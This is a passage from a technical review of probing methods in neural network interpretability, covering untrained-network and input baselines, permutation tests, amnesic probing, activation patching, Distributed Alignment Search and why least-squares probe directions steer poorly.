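Cagnetta and Acevedo tried to extend their results from the grammar to five real language models with up to 9 billion weights. The hidden variables are unknown for these models, so they used the features of sparse autoencoders as stand-ins. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation into many components, only a few of which are active at once. In deeper layers, features stayed active over longer stretches of text, and activations far apart in the text resembled each other more, as in the grammar. Removing one long-lasting feature reduced this resemblance by 3 to 13 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for a short-lived one.

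The parallel with the grammar is suggestive, but the result of the removal test was nearly guaranteed, because removing a component that two vectors share almost always reduces their dot product. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured the effect on the activations, not on the models' predictions.

Another approach is to give a large model a task with a known best answer. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies Gemma-2 9B, a language model with 9 billion weights, on a flight recommendation task. A simulated user has hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. A program called the Bayesian assistant can calculate the exact belief about the user's preferences after every round.

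The study compared three versions of the model: the original, one trained further on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, and one trained further on the user's true choices. The assistant's recommendations are sometimes wrong because it has limited evidence. In the fifth round, the Bayes-trained version agreed with the assistant 84 percent of the time and the version trained on true choices agreed 69 percent of the time, while the original did hardly better than chance.

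Linear probes for the belief after four rounds put the models in the same order. The KL divergence from the exact belief was 0.25 for the Bayes-trained version and 0.40 for the version trained on true choices. The probe on the original model did no better than a uniform guess over preferences, which gave 0.62 to 0.77 depending on the flight feature. The original model is a better control here than one with random weights because it can already read the prompts, so the difference must come from learning the task.

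To test whether the models use the belief, Tsvilodub and colleagues blended the activations with average activations from conversations in which the user had a strong preference, such as one for cheap flights. They checked whether the model's recommendation changed when the assistant's would change and stayed the same when the assistant's would not. A model unaffected by the intervention would score 0.5. The Bayes-trained version scored 0.77, and the version trained on true choices scored 0.52. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

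However, small edits had no effect, and the intervention had to cover 8 layers and 33 positions, which suggests that the belief is spread out. In the upper layers, probes could still read the belief, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation. The 0.52 may be a little unfair, because Tsvilodub and colleagues had chosen the layers and positions for the Bayes-trained version.

A different test, which doesn't depend on that choice, used the assistant's own formula to choose a flight based on the beliefs the probes had decoded. For the Bayes-trained version, these choices matched the exact assistant's 86 percent of the time, hardly more often than the model's own recommendations did. For the version trained on true choices, they matched 78 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the model's own recommendations. This version's activations therefore contained information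 about the user that a linear probe could extract but the model did not fully use. A high probe score would have overstated what the model does with its belief.

The best answer is known here because Tsvilodub and colleagues designed the user, giving it four preferences that can each take five values. The comparison covers what Gemma learned about this user during additional training on one highly structured task. It doesn't cover the much larger body of text from which Gemma had already learned to read the prompts.

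## Comparison with untrained networks and with the input itself

A probe can score well on a network that has learned nothing, as X's probes did on untrained transformers. Random labels can't reveal this because they test the probe without changing the network, so researchers use two other comparisons. An untrained-network control fits the same probe to a network with the same architecture and random weights. An input baseline makes the same prediction from the raw input, or from simple features of it, without the network's activations.

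### Why random networks score well

Suppose that the input is two bits, $a$ and $b$, and the property is whether they differ. No linear probe on the bits can identify it. Now add one unit that outputs $\max(0, a+b-1)$, which is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum

$$a + b - 2\max(0,\; a+b-1)$$

is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Random weights are unlikely to produce exactly this unit, but they don't have to. A layer with enough random units gives each of the four possible inputs a list of numbers that is linearly independent of the other three lists, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of the four. The layer spreads the input over many arbitrary features, and fitting the probe finds a useful combination of them.

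Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state a general version. Let $f(x)$ be the activations of a random network and $z(x)$ the latent variables. If $z$ is smooth enough, in a sense that depends on the kind of random features, then for any tolerance $\epsilon$ a sufficiently wide random network will almost certainly allow a linear readout $W$ with

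$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert W f(x) - z(x)\rVert^2 \le \epsilon.$$

One simulation drew pairs of numbers from a square, turned each pair into 256 random cosine waves and passed these through a small network with random weights. A linear probe recovered the original pair almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide.

The result doesn't say how wide a network must be for a given property, and the required width can be large. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) points out that random features are limited even when the target is a simple weighted sum of the inputs, because a probe can only use combinations of the random directions it receives. For example, if the input consists of 1,000 independent numbers with equal variance, a probe on 100 random weighted sums of them can explain on average only a tenth of the variance of such a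 target.

Kutluozen and colleagues also tested a network of realistic size, the image model DINOv3, on drawings of four people and two animals. Linear probes on its 768-number activations predicted the figures' positions with an $R^2$ of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. But these probes used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. A fixed penalty restricts probes on a random network more, because the useful features there vary less and need larger weights. When the researchers tuned the penalty, the random network's score rose to 0.66, closing more than half of the gap. Most of the remaining gap was in predicting the positions of the animals, which are small.

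A random network also keeps the structure of its architecture. According to *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections, Random Fourier Features* (2021), a tutorial on random features, image networks that pool over neighbouring positions respond selectively to certain spatial frequencies and tolerate shifts of the image even with random weights. In language models, random layers preserve information about word identity. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for features in individual activation dimensions, where a score of 0.5 is chance. Untrained versions of three language models scored between 0.60 and 0.68, and the trained versions scored between 0.76 and 0.84. The paper attributes the untrained models' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers.

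### What each baseline isolates

An embedding is the vector that a language model looks up for each token before its first layer. Training adjusts both the embeddings and the layers, also called blocks, so an experimenter can randomise either or both.

| Baseline | What it shares with the trained model | What a higher score on the trained activations shows |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input features | Only the input | The activations make the property easier to read than these features do |
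| Random weights throughout | Architecture | Training helped somewhere in the network |
| Embeddings alone | Learned token vectors | The blocks add something, perhaps only by mixing in context |
| Trained embeddings, random blocks | Learned token vectors and architecture | Training the blocks helped |
| Earlier checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Later training helped |

The strength of an input baseline depends on its features. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw a test during training, calls for the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the two sets of items. Checkpoints let the experimenter compare the rise in probe accuracy with other changes during training, as Parley did with the transformer's loss. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) applies the same probing method at successive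 checkpoints of a language model and reports that two kinds of moral contrast became readable 4,000 training steps apart.

Researchers can also compare a model with one pretrained on other data. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) compares three medical-image encoders that differ only in their weights: one pretrained on brain scans, one on CT scans and one untrained. A probe can identify the site where a scan was made even from the untrained encoder. If a probe could decode some other property equally well from both pretrained encoders but not from the untrained one, that result would be due more to pretraining in general than to training on brain scans.

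Probing for city locations shows why one baseline is rarely enough. Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes can read the coordinates of places from Llama-2, and took this as evidence of the ingredients of a world model. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) re-examined this finding using GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors computed from word co-occurrence. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each place name and fitted the same kind of probe to the averages. The table gives results for 6,690 held-out places, with latitude first. The last column measures how well a probe orders places within the same country.

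| Representation | $R^2$ | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, embedding of the last token | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, average embedding of the name | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 |

The later layers clearly add something that averaging the embeddings can't supply. But predicting the average coordinates of each place's country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Most of Llama-2's advantage could therefore come from identifying the right country, and the weak correlations within countries suggest that it does. Barenholtz also tried fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name. For the places they cover, these vectors reached an $R^2$ of 0.79 on both coordinates, about the same as the language model Pythia-2.8B,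 although their median error was twice as large (2,448 km against 1,192 km).

This baseline makes a high $R^2$ weaker evidence that Llama-2 has a map, but it doesn't show that Llama-2 lacks one, and Barenholtz doesn't claim that it does. Fixed vectors are also learned from text, so the comparison separates what word associations can supply from what further processing adds. Barenholtz did not randomise the model's blocks, so the comparison doesn't test whether the further processing depends on their training.

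### The dead salmon test

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they deliberately made many comparisons without correcting for the number, and so found parts of the brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks produces similar findings, and proposes testing them against randomised networks.

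1. Fit the probe to the trained network and record its score, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Randomise the weights, fit a new probe in the same way and record its score. Do this $B$ times to get $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$.
3. Calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{I}\{T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1},$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

The formula counts the randomised networks that did at least as well as the trained one. If the trained network were another draw from the same random family, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores, so the chance of getting $\hat p \le 0.05$ would be at most 5 percent. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself and prevents a p-value of zero. The smallest possible value is $1/(B+1)$, or about 0.048 with 20 randomised networks and 0.0099 with 100. Testing many layers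 requires more randomised networks, because correcting for multiple comparisons lowers the p-value threshold. For 13 layers, the simplest correction (Bonferroni's) lowers it to about 0.0038, which takes at least 259 randomised networks to reach.

The first of the study's three experiments used BERT and 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews. The researchers averaged each layer's activations over a sentence and trained a linear probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish any layer from 100 random re-initialisations of BERT. Random layers still preserve information about which words a sentence contains, and words like "awful" are strong clues to its sentiment. Noisy scores also made differences harder to detect. Each probe had about 900 training sentences and 768 numbers per activation,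 so a linear classifier without a penalty on its weights could fit almost any labelling, which makes scores on new sentences noisy. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might have distinguished them from the random ones.

In the second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech in 500 sentences. Probes on the network's layers did much better than a baseline that always guesses the most common tag, but only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the same layers of randomised networks. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is available from the tokens alone and is still present after they pass through random layers.

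For the third, they used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and the place names from Gurnee and Tegmark's study. This time they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the blocks, the comparison missing from Barenholtz's study. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random blocks lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained blocks raised it slightly. In the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones.

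That last number measures how certain the difference is, not how large. $R^2$ varies little among randomised networks with the same embeddings, so even a modest gain can amount to many standard deviations. The experiment shows that training the blocks of Pythia-160m made coordinates easier for a probe to read. The researchers conclude that the model learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain, but Barenholtz's evidence from larger models suggests that much of such a gain could come from sorting places into countries.

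Randomising the embeddings as well as the blocks would have given the trained model a larger advantage, and a reader might have credited the blocks with geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

### A molecule designer and a looped transformer

The control gave very different results in two studies from 2026. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) probed SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules by choosing a sequence of chemical reactions. SynFlowNet was trained with a reward for drug-likeness, a standard score that combines several chemical properties. The study used linear probes to predict eleven properties of 32,054 molecules from the network's activations.

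Probes on the trained network predicted molecular size with an $R^2$ of 0.996 and identified molecules with a halogen atom without error, while probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance. The researchers then gave the same molecules to an untrained network with the same architecture. Probes on this network predicted drug-likeness with an $R^2$ of 0.581, compared with 0.586 for the trained network. Training the network improved the probe's score by at most 0.036 on any property, and the untrained network did marginally better on size.

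This happens because all eleven properties are fixed functions of the molecule's atoms and bonds, which the network receives as input. A network that combines information from neighbouring atoms and then pools it over the molecule makes many of these properties easy to read, whatever its weights. Ordinary chemical descriptors, with no network, gave an $R^2$ of 0.61 for drug-likeness. When the researchers made the test molecules structurally unlike the training ones, the descriptors' $R^2$ fell to 0.57, and the trained network did slightly better. The researchers did not run the untrained network on that split, so their results don't establish that this advantage came from learned chemistry.

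A S and colleagues used only one untrained network, so a dead salmon test could not give a p-value below 1/2. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the differences are too small to matter even if they are real. Training did change the network, since the trained version generates synthesisable molecules with high scores and the untrained one can't. They conclude that probes of this kind are insensitive to what training accomplished.

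Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, got the opposite result. Their looped transformer, which applies the same block of four layers eight times, reads the links of a ring of 16 nodes in shuffled order, then has to start at one node and follow the links for a given number of steps. They used linear probes to predict each node along the way from the activation just before the answer. For four-step walks, the intermediate nodes became readable one after another as the loop progressed, although training never rewarded the model for naming them.

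The same probes stayed within 0.008 of chance (1/16) at every depth and for every step on an untrained version of the looped model. A linear probe can't easily assemble the answer from random features here, because the links have to be looked up in sequence and there are more than a trillion possible rings. An ordinary transformer with 32 separate layers, trained at the same learning rate, was an even closer comparison. It failed the task, and probes could read at most the first step, late in the network. The probes' success on the looped model therefore depends on the model having learned the task, not merely on its having been trained.

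### Whether any baseline can show structure

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argue that even when a probe clearly outperforms a baseline, this doesn't show that the language model represents grammar. They trained probes to name a word's neighbours from its activation alone, choosing among 8,282 words, to test the common assumption that a probe given one word's activation can't combine information from several words. With BERT, the probes named the next word correctly up to 62 percent of the time, the previous word up to 51 percent, and words three positions away up to 15 percent. At layer 0, before BERT mixes in context, accuracy was at most 12 percent for any neighbour.

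A probe for grammar might learn the task from a list of nearby words alone. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that none of the usual baselines can reject it. Random word vectors and random labels test memorisation. Embeddings alone contain no context, so beating them may only show that context helps. An untrained contextual network is a stronger baseline because it mixes in neighbouring words, but a trained network may preserve those words in a form the probe can use more easily, without representing any grammar. Kunz and Kuhlmann similarly explain why parts of speech are easiest to read from lower layers and sentence structure from middle ones. Immediate neighbours are also clearest in lower layers, and more distant words in middle ones.

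The size of the probe's training set can reverse a comparison. A probe predicting the grammatical relation between two words did better on BERT's layer 0 than on layer 6 when trained on up to 1,024 examples, but worse when trained on more. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that the probe first learns simple clues, such as the word "the", which are clearer in layer 0, before context blurs them.

In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) respond to a related complaint, that trained and random encoders often score about the same. They attribute the similar scores to the test data. In 17 datasets for probing language models, they looked for test items that also occur in the training set and always have the same label there, so that a probe could label them correctly by memorizing the training set. In one part-of-speech dataset, 90 percent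 of the test items were of this kind. They then removed these items and compared BERT with a random version of it. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes in percent. The scores on the full test sets are calculated from the relative drops reported in the paper.

| Task (dataset) | Full test set, trained / random | Filtered test set, trained / random |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (English Web Treebank) | 94 / 63 | 80 / 26 |
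| Named entities (CoNLL-2003) | 97 / 83 | 88 / 54 |
| Relations between nouns (SemEval) | 56 / 23 | 55 / 22 |
| Whether two words are linked (Penn Treebank) | 69 / 66 | 64 / 63 |
| What a pronoun refers to (DPR) | 51 / 50 | 48 / 50 |

For parts of speech and named entities, memorised items hid much of the difference between the encoders. The random encoder did well largely because a probe could recognise words it had seen before. For relations between nouns, the difference was already large and few items needed removing. For the last two tasks, there was almost no difference before or after memorised items were removed.

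These results are good evidence that training made most of the properties easier to read, but they don't answer Kunz and Kuhlmann's objection. After the filtering, a probe can no longer succeed by looking up the word itself, but it can still use the identity of neighbouring words. Some of the larger gap may not involve context. If "sofa" is missing from the training set, the probe can still guess that it is a noun because a trained embedding places it near "chair", which a random embedding would not do. Keeping BERT's embeddings and randomising its blocks would show how much of the gap comes from the embeddings.

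The two studies are about different claims. Comparison with a random encoder can support the claim that training put a property in the activations, and Ray Choudhury and Kalra show that cleaner test data make the comparison better evidence for this. Kunz and Kuhlmann are right that it can't show in what form the model holds the property. A better input baseline would give the probe the embeddings of the neighbouring words directly, much as X gave it the last four symbols, and this would narrow the possibilities. If the probe were still more accurate on the trained activations, it would have to be using something that an uncompressed list of neighbours doesn't offer, though Kunz and Kuhlmann could reply that this is just a more convenient encoding of the same words.

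### What a tie with an untrained network means

When a probe scores the same on trained and untrained networks, the trained network may still have the property, because the comparison only shows that training didn't change this score. For example, after two symbols from the two-state machine, a probe predicts the state equally accurately from a trained network that represents the exact belief and from an untrained one that passes on only the latest symbol, and only log loss distinguishes them.

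Sometimes the score can't rise any further, as with molecular size in SynFlowNet. In other cases, the probe can't detect what training added. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's probes received the average of two words' activations. A linear probe on an average can only add up a separate score for each word, so it can't check whether the two words fit together, which a grammatical link depends on. On the filtered Penn Treebank data, the linear probe found almost no difference between BERT and the random encoder, but a probe with a hidden layer scored 87 percent on BERT and 80 percent on the random encoder.

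A low score on the trained network doesn't prove that the property is absent either. *Excess Separability* notes that a failed linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the chosen point. One of Sesodia and colleagues' looped models answered 99 percent of eight-step questions correctly, although the nodes at steps two to seven never passed the researchers' threshold for being readable. The model may have encoded these nodes in another form or position, or used a method that doesn't visit them in turn.

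Probe accuracy can understate an effect of training that another measurement reveals. Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the prediction in reverse, measuring how much of the variation in DINOv3's activations the figures' positions explain. The positions explained 18 percent for the trained model and 2 percent for the random one, a ninefold difference, whereas the trained model's ordinary probe score, with a tuned penalty, was only about 1.4 times the random model's. The reverse measure can also mislead. For example, on two other image sets, dSprites and MPI3D, the trained model's activations predicted the latent variables better than the random model's did, but the latent variables explained a smaller share of the variation in the trained model's activations. The random model's activations varied in only a few directions on these sets, so a few latent variables could account for most of the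 variation without any learning.

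## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A model can learn a property without using it, so higher probe accuracy on a trained model than on an untrained one doesn't show that the output depends on what the probe finds. Researchers test for use either by training a model on data in which the property cannot help with the task, or by changing the activations and seeing how the output responds.

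### Properties that cannot help the task

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, took the first approach. They trained models to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. From about 393,000 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in this set, so it cannot help a model choose between the three answers. They built similar sets in which every subject, or every direct object, is singular. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large random samples of the full data.

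They then trained probes with one hidden layer to predict the property from the models' sentence vectors, using new sentences in which the property did vary. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. No word that reveals the answer appeared in both the probe's training and test sets, so memorising words could not help. The table gives the range of probe accuracies, in percent, across four models.

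| Property | Constant in the model's training data | Varied in the model's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 78.4–82.8 | 80.4–82.9 |
| Number of the subject | 75.7–79.5 | 76.6–81.5 |
| Number of the object | 72.4–75.5 | 72.7–76.1 |

Most of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When one of the models started from random word vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. Even with random starting vectors, accuracy was about the same whether tense had varied in the training data (63.8 percent) or not (63.1 percent).

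A second experiment used strings of the letters a and b. The network's task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a c into half the strings at random. The network solved the task perfectly, and a probe could detect from its activations whether a string contained a c with 90.3 percent accuracy. The researchers also tried to remove this information by training the network so that a second classifier could not detect the c. At one setting, the second classifier's accuracy fell to 47.8 percent, while the probe's rose to 95.3 percent.

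Ravichander and colleagues conclude that networks encode properties incidentally. They didn't probe an untrained network, so the properties may have survived the network's processing without training having done anything to preserve them. That gap hardly matters for whether the model uses the properties. It matters more that a property that can't help the model might still affect its output by accident. A model that has seen only past-tense verbs has had no reason either to respond sensibly to a present-tense verb or to ignore it. Finding out whether tense affects its output requires an intervention.

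### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, delete a property from the activations and measure the damage.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the directions that the classifier uses. For one direction $w$ of length 1, this means replacing each activation $h$ with $h - (w \cdot h)\,w$.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered activations and delete its directions too. Repeat until the classifier is at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
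4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and compare its output with the original.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Without any deletion, it was right 94 percent of the time because the word itself was in the input. Deleting any directions does some damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions as a comparison.

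| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Word accuracy, random directions deleted | Word accuracy, property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
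| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe can easily find phrase boundaries in BERT's representations, yet removing that information made BERT's predictions very slightly better. Elazar and colleagues also report that, across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy didn't correlate with how much removing a property harmed BERT's predictions. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation, so the phrase boundary result is better evidence that a probe can find a property the model doesn't use.

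The part-of-speech results are evidence of use, because the damage was of the kind that Harding's Use criterion requires. In a version of the experiment that hid the word from BERT, deleting the 12 tags lowered accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82 to 17 percent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34 percent. BERT started to predict words like "rotate" and "say" where "and" and "of" belonged.

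The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence about whether the model uses them. The method deleted 738 of the activation's 768 directions, and deleting 738 at random was almost as destructive. As another control, the researchers gave the model the deleted labels back and retrained its output layer. This brought accuracy back to about 93 percent or more for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74 percent, so deleting grammatical relations had removed other information as well.

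A model may use a property in earlier layers even if its last layer doesn't. When the word to be predicted was hidden, deleting information about phrase boundaries from some of BERT's middle layers made its predictions worse. The method also deletes only what a linear classifier can find, which may include features that merely correlate with the property.

### Swapping and steering

Researchers can also replace information instead of deleting it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure, activation patching. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component carries information about the landmark, and the model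 uses that information to answer.

One can also swap a single direction. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations for two inputs and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the new activation for input B is

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

This sets the coordinate along $v$ to its value for A and leaves everything else as it was for B. In steering, by contrast, the researcher chooses the new value. For a probe with weights $w$, the smallest edit that raises its prediction by $\delta$ is

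$$\Delta h = \frac{\delta\,w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}.$$

A probe's direction is intervention-faithful if editing the activation along it changes the output the way a change in the probed variable should. Swapping in a value that the model produced on another input is less likely than a large steering edit to create an activation the model would not normally produce.

### Learning a direction from its effects

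All these methods need a direction, and training a probe selects one by how well it predicts the property. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which selects directions by their effect on the model's output.

The researcher first proposes an algorithm for the task, with intermediate variables. Suppose the inputs are four objects and the answer is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. If we replace the result for the first pair with the result from another input, the algorithm gives a definite new answer. DAS looks for a part of the activation that changes the network's answer in the same way when we swap it:

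$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P_0\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P_1\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big).$$

Here $R$ rotates the activation into new coordinates, $P_1$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable, and $P_0$ keeps all the others. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps in which the two answers match.

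A small example from Geiger and colleagues shows why the rotation matters. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the units add up to more than 1.8. For the input (0, 1) the units are −0.34 and 0.94, and for (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. Replacing the first input of (0, 1) with 1 should change the answer to "true", but if we copy only the first unit from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the answer stays "false". If we instead undo the rotation, copy the first value, and rotate back, the units become 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer is "true".

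In the task with four objects, DAS scored 100 percent on the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, while the best alignment with groups of individual units scored 73 percent. A rival algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object instead of checking a pair, scored about 52 percent, no better than chance. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on DAS's training data.

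A perfect score can still give the wrong impression of what the model computes. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT that judged pairs of sentences differing in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a part of the activation that behaved perfectly as the variable "the first word entails the second". But when they searched within that part, they could split it almost perfectly into two pieces, one for each word's identity. The model was representing the two words there rather than the relation between them. The same search found no such split in the four-object network, which suggests that this network does represent whether a pair matches.

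### Accurate probes that steer badly

The most accurate linear probe often doesn't give the best direction for steering, and *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows why. The paper compares ordinary least squares, which minimises only the squared error of the predictions, with ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights.

It helps to describe the activations by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that the coordinates along them are uncorrelated. Let $z_j$ be the coordinate of example $j$ along one component and $f_j$ the target, both with their averages subtracted. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, one can find the weight $w$ on each component separately by minimising

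$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\,(\sum_j z_j^2 + \lambda) = \sum_j z_j f_j$, and dividing by the number of examples $n$ gives

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z,f)}{\mathrm{var}(z) + \lambda/n}.$$

Ordinary least squares is the case $\lambda = 0$. Now take a component that has nothing to do with the target. In a finite sample, its covariance with the target will not be exactly zero but typically about $\sigma_z \sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations. Dividing by the variance $\sigma_z^2$ gives a weight of about

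$$|w| \approx \frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_z\sqrt{n}},$$

which grows without limit as the component gets quieter, meaning that the activations vary less along it.

These large weights barely affect the predictions, because the component's contribution, $wz$, is typically about $\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$ however small its variance. But they can dominate the probe's direction. Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. A useful component has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, and an irrelevant component has a standard deviation of 0.001. Least squares gives them weights of 0.5 and about 10, so the smallest edit that raises the prediction by 1 moves the activation by only 0.005 along the useful component. With $\lambda = 1$, the weights become 0.5 and 0.1, and the smallest such edit moves the activation by 1.9 along the useful component.

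Emneby and colleagues tested this on two models. The first was the published transformer trained on Mess3, the three-state process whose beliefs form a fractal. They fitted probes to the exact belief at the model's final normalisation step, steered towards 496 beliefs and compared the model's forecasts with those the beliefs imply. The second was Llama-2-7B. They prompted it with the names of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century, each followed by "was born in 19". They probed layer 8 for the year of birth and swapped the activations' component along the probe's direction between people. The predicted decade should then move to the other person's.

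They used DAS as a reference and chose the ridge penalty that gave the best intervention results. Both losses are mean squared errors, and lower is better.

| Model | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Mess3 | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
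| Mess3 | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On Mess3, the least-squares probe's error was about 40 times lower than the ridge probe's, but its intervention loss was about 110 times higher. Steering along the least-squares direction had almost no effect on the output. On Llama-2-7B, swapping the least-squares direction gave the same loss as doing nothing. Swapping the ridge direction roughly halved the loss, but this is still far from full control. The typical error fell only from about 3.7 orders of magnitude to 2.7.

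On Mess3, a single component with a variance of $10^{-18}$ (a standard deviation of a billionth) held 91.5 percent of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Variation that small could be rounding error. Such components might together have an effect that none has alone, so the researchers ran DAS on the seven heaviest components in Mess3 and the 100 heaviest in Llama-2-7B. They found no direction that changed the output. The swaps in these tests stayed within the values that the models produce, so a much larger change might still have affected the output.

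Ridge regression can give little weight to a direction even when the activations vary a lot along it. As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariance with the target, so a high-variance component unrelated to the target gets almost no weight. In Llama-2-7B, the largest component has a variance of about 25,600, but the best ridge direction gives it little weight.

Testing the probes on new data would have revealed the problem for Llama-2-7B. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the people, the least-squares probe's loss rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38 on the held-out people, while the ridge probe's barely changed (0.27 and 0.28). The least-squares probe had to fit 4,096 weights to data from 6,400 people, so it picked up many chance covariances that didn't recur in new people.

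For Mess3, the least-squares probe's error on held-out sequences was still less than a tenth of the ridge probe's (0.00043 against 0.0049). Chance cannot explain its weights, because the full dataset contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, each weighted by its exact probability. The quiet components have a small but stable relationship with the belief, and this relationship recurs in new sequences even though the model's output does not depend on it. Held-out accuracy can therefore show that a relationship recurs, but not that the model uses it.

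Emneby and colleagues leave open where this relationship comes from, but part of the explanation may be geometric. After the final normalisation, the model does little more than apply the output weights, which give each of the three symbols a score. The forecast depends only on the differences between those scores, so only about two directions of the activation can affect it. Each difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, and is therefore a curved function of the belief. A linear probe confined to those two directions must therefore distort the triangle of beliefs, as the ridge and DAS reconstructions visibly do. To remove the distortion, a probe has to use directions that do not affect the output.

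The original Mess3 study also used unregularised regression, so some of the precision of its sharp fractal probably comes from information that the output doesn't use. The output does depend on something close to the belief, since the ridge direction steers it well. But as with X's state forcing, this success is less impressive because the steering took place at the last step of the model. The Llama-2-7B effect is smaller, but it comes from layer 8, with most of the network still to follow.

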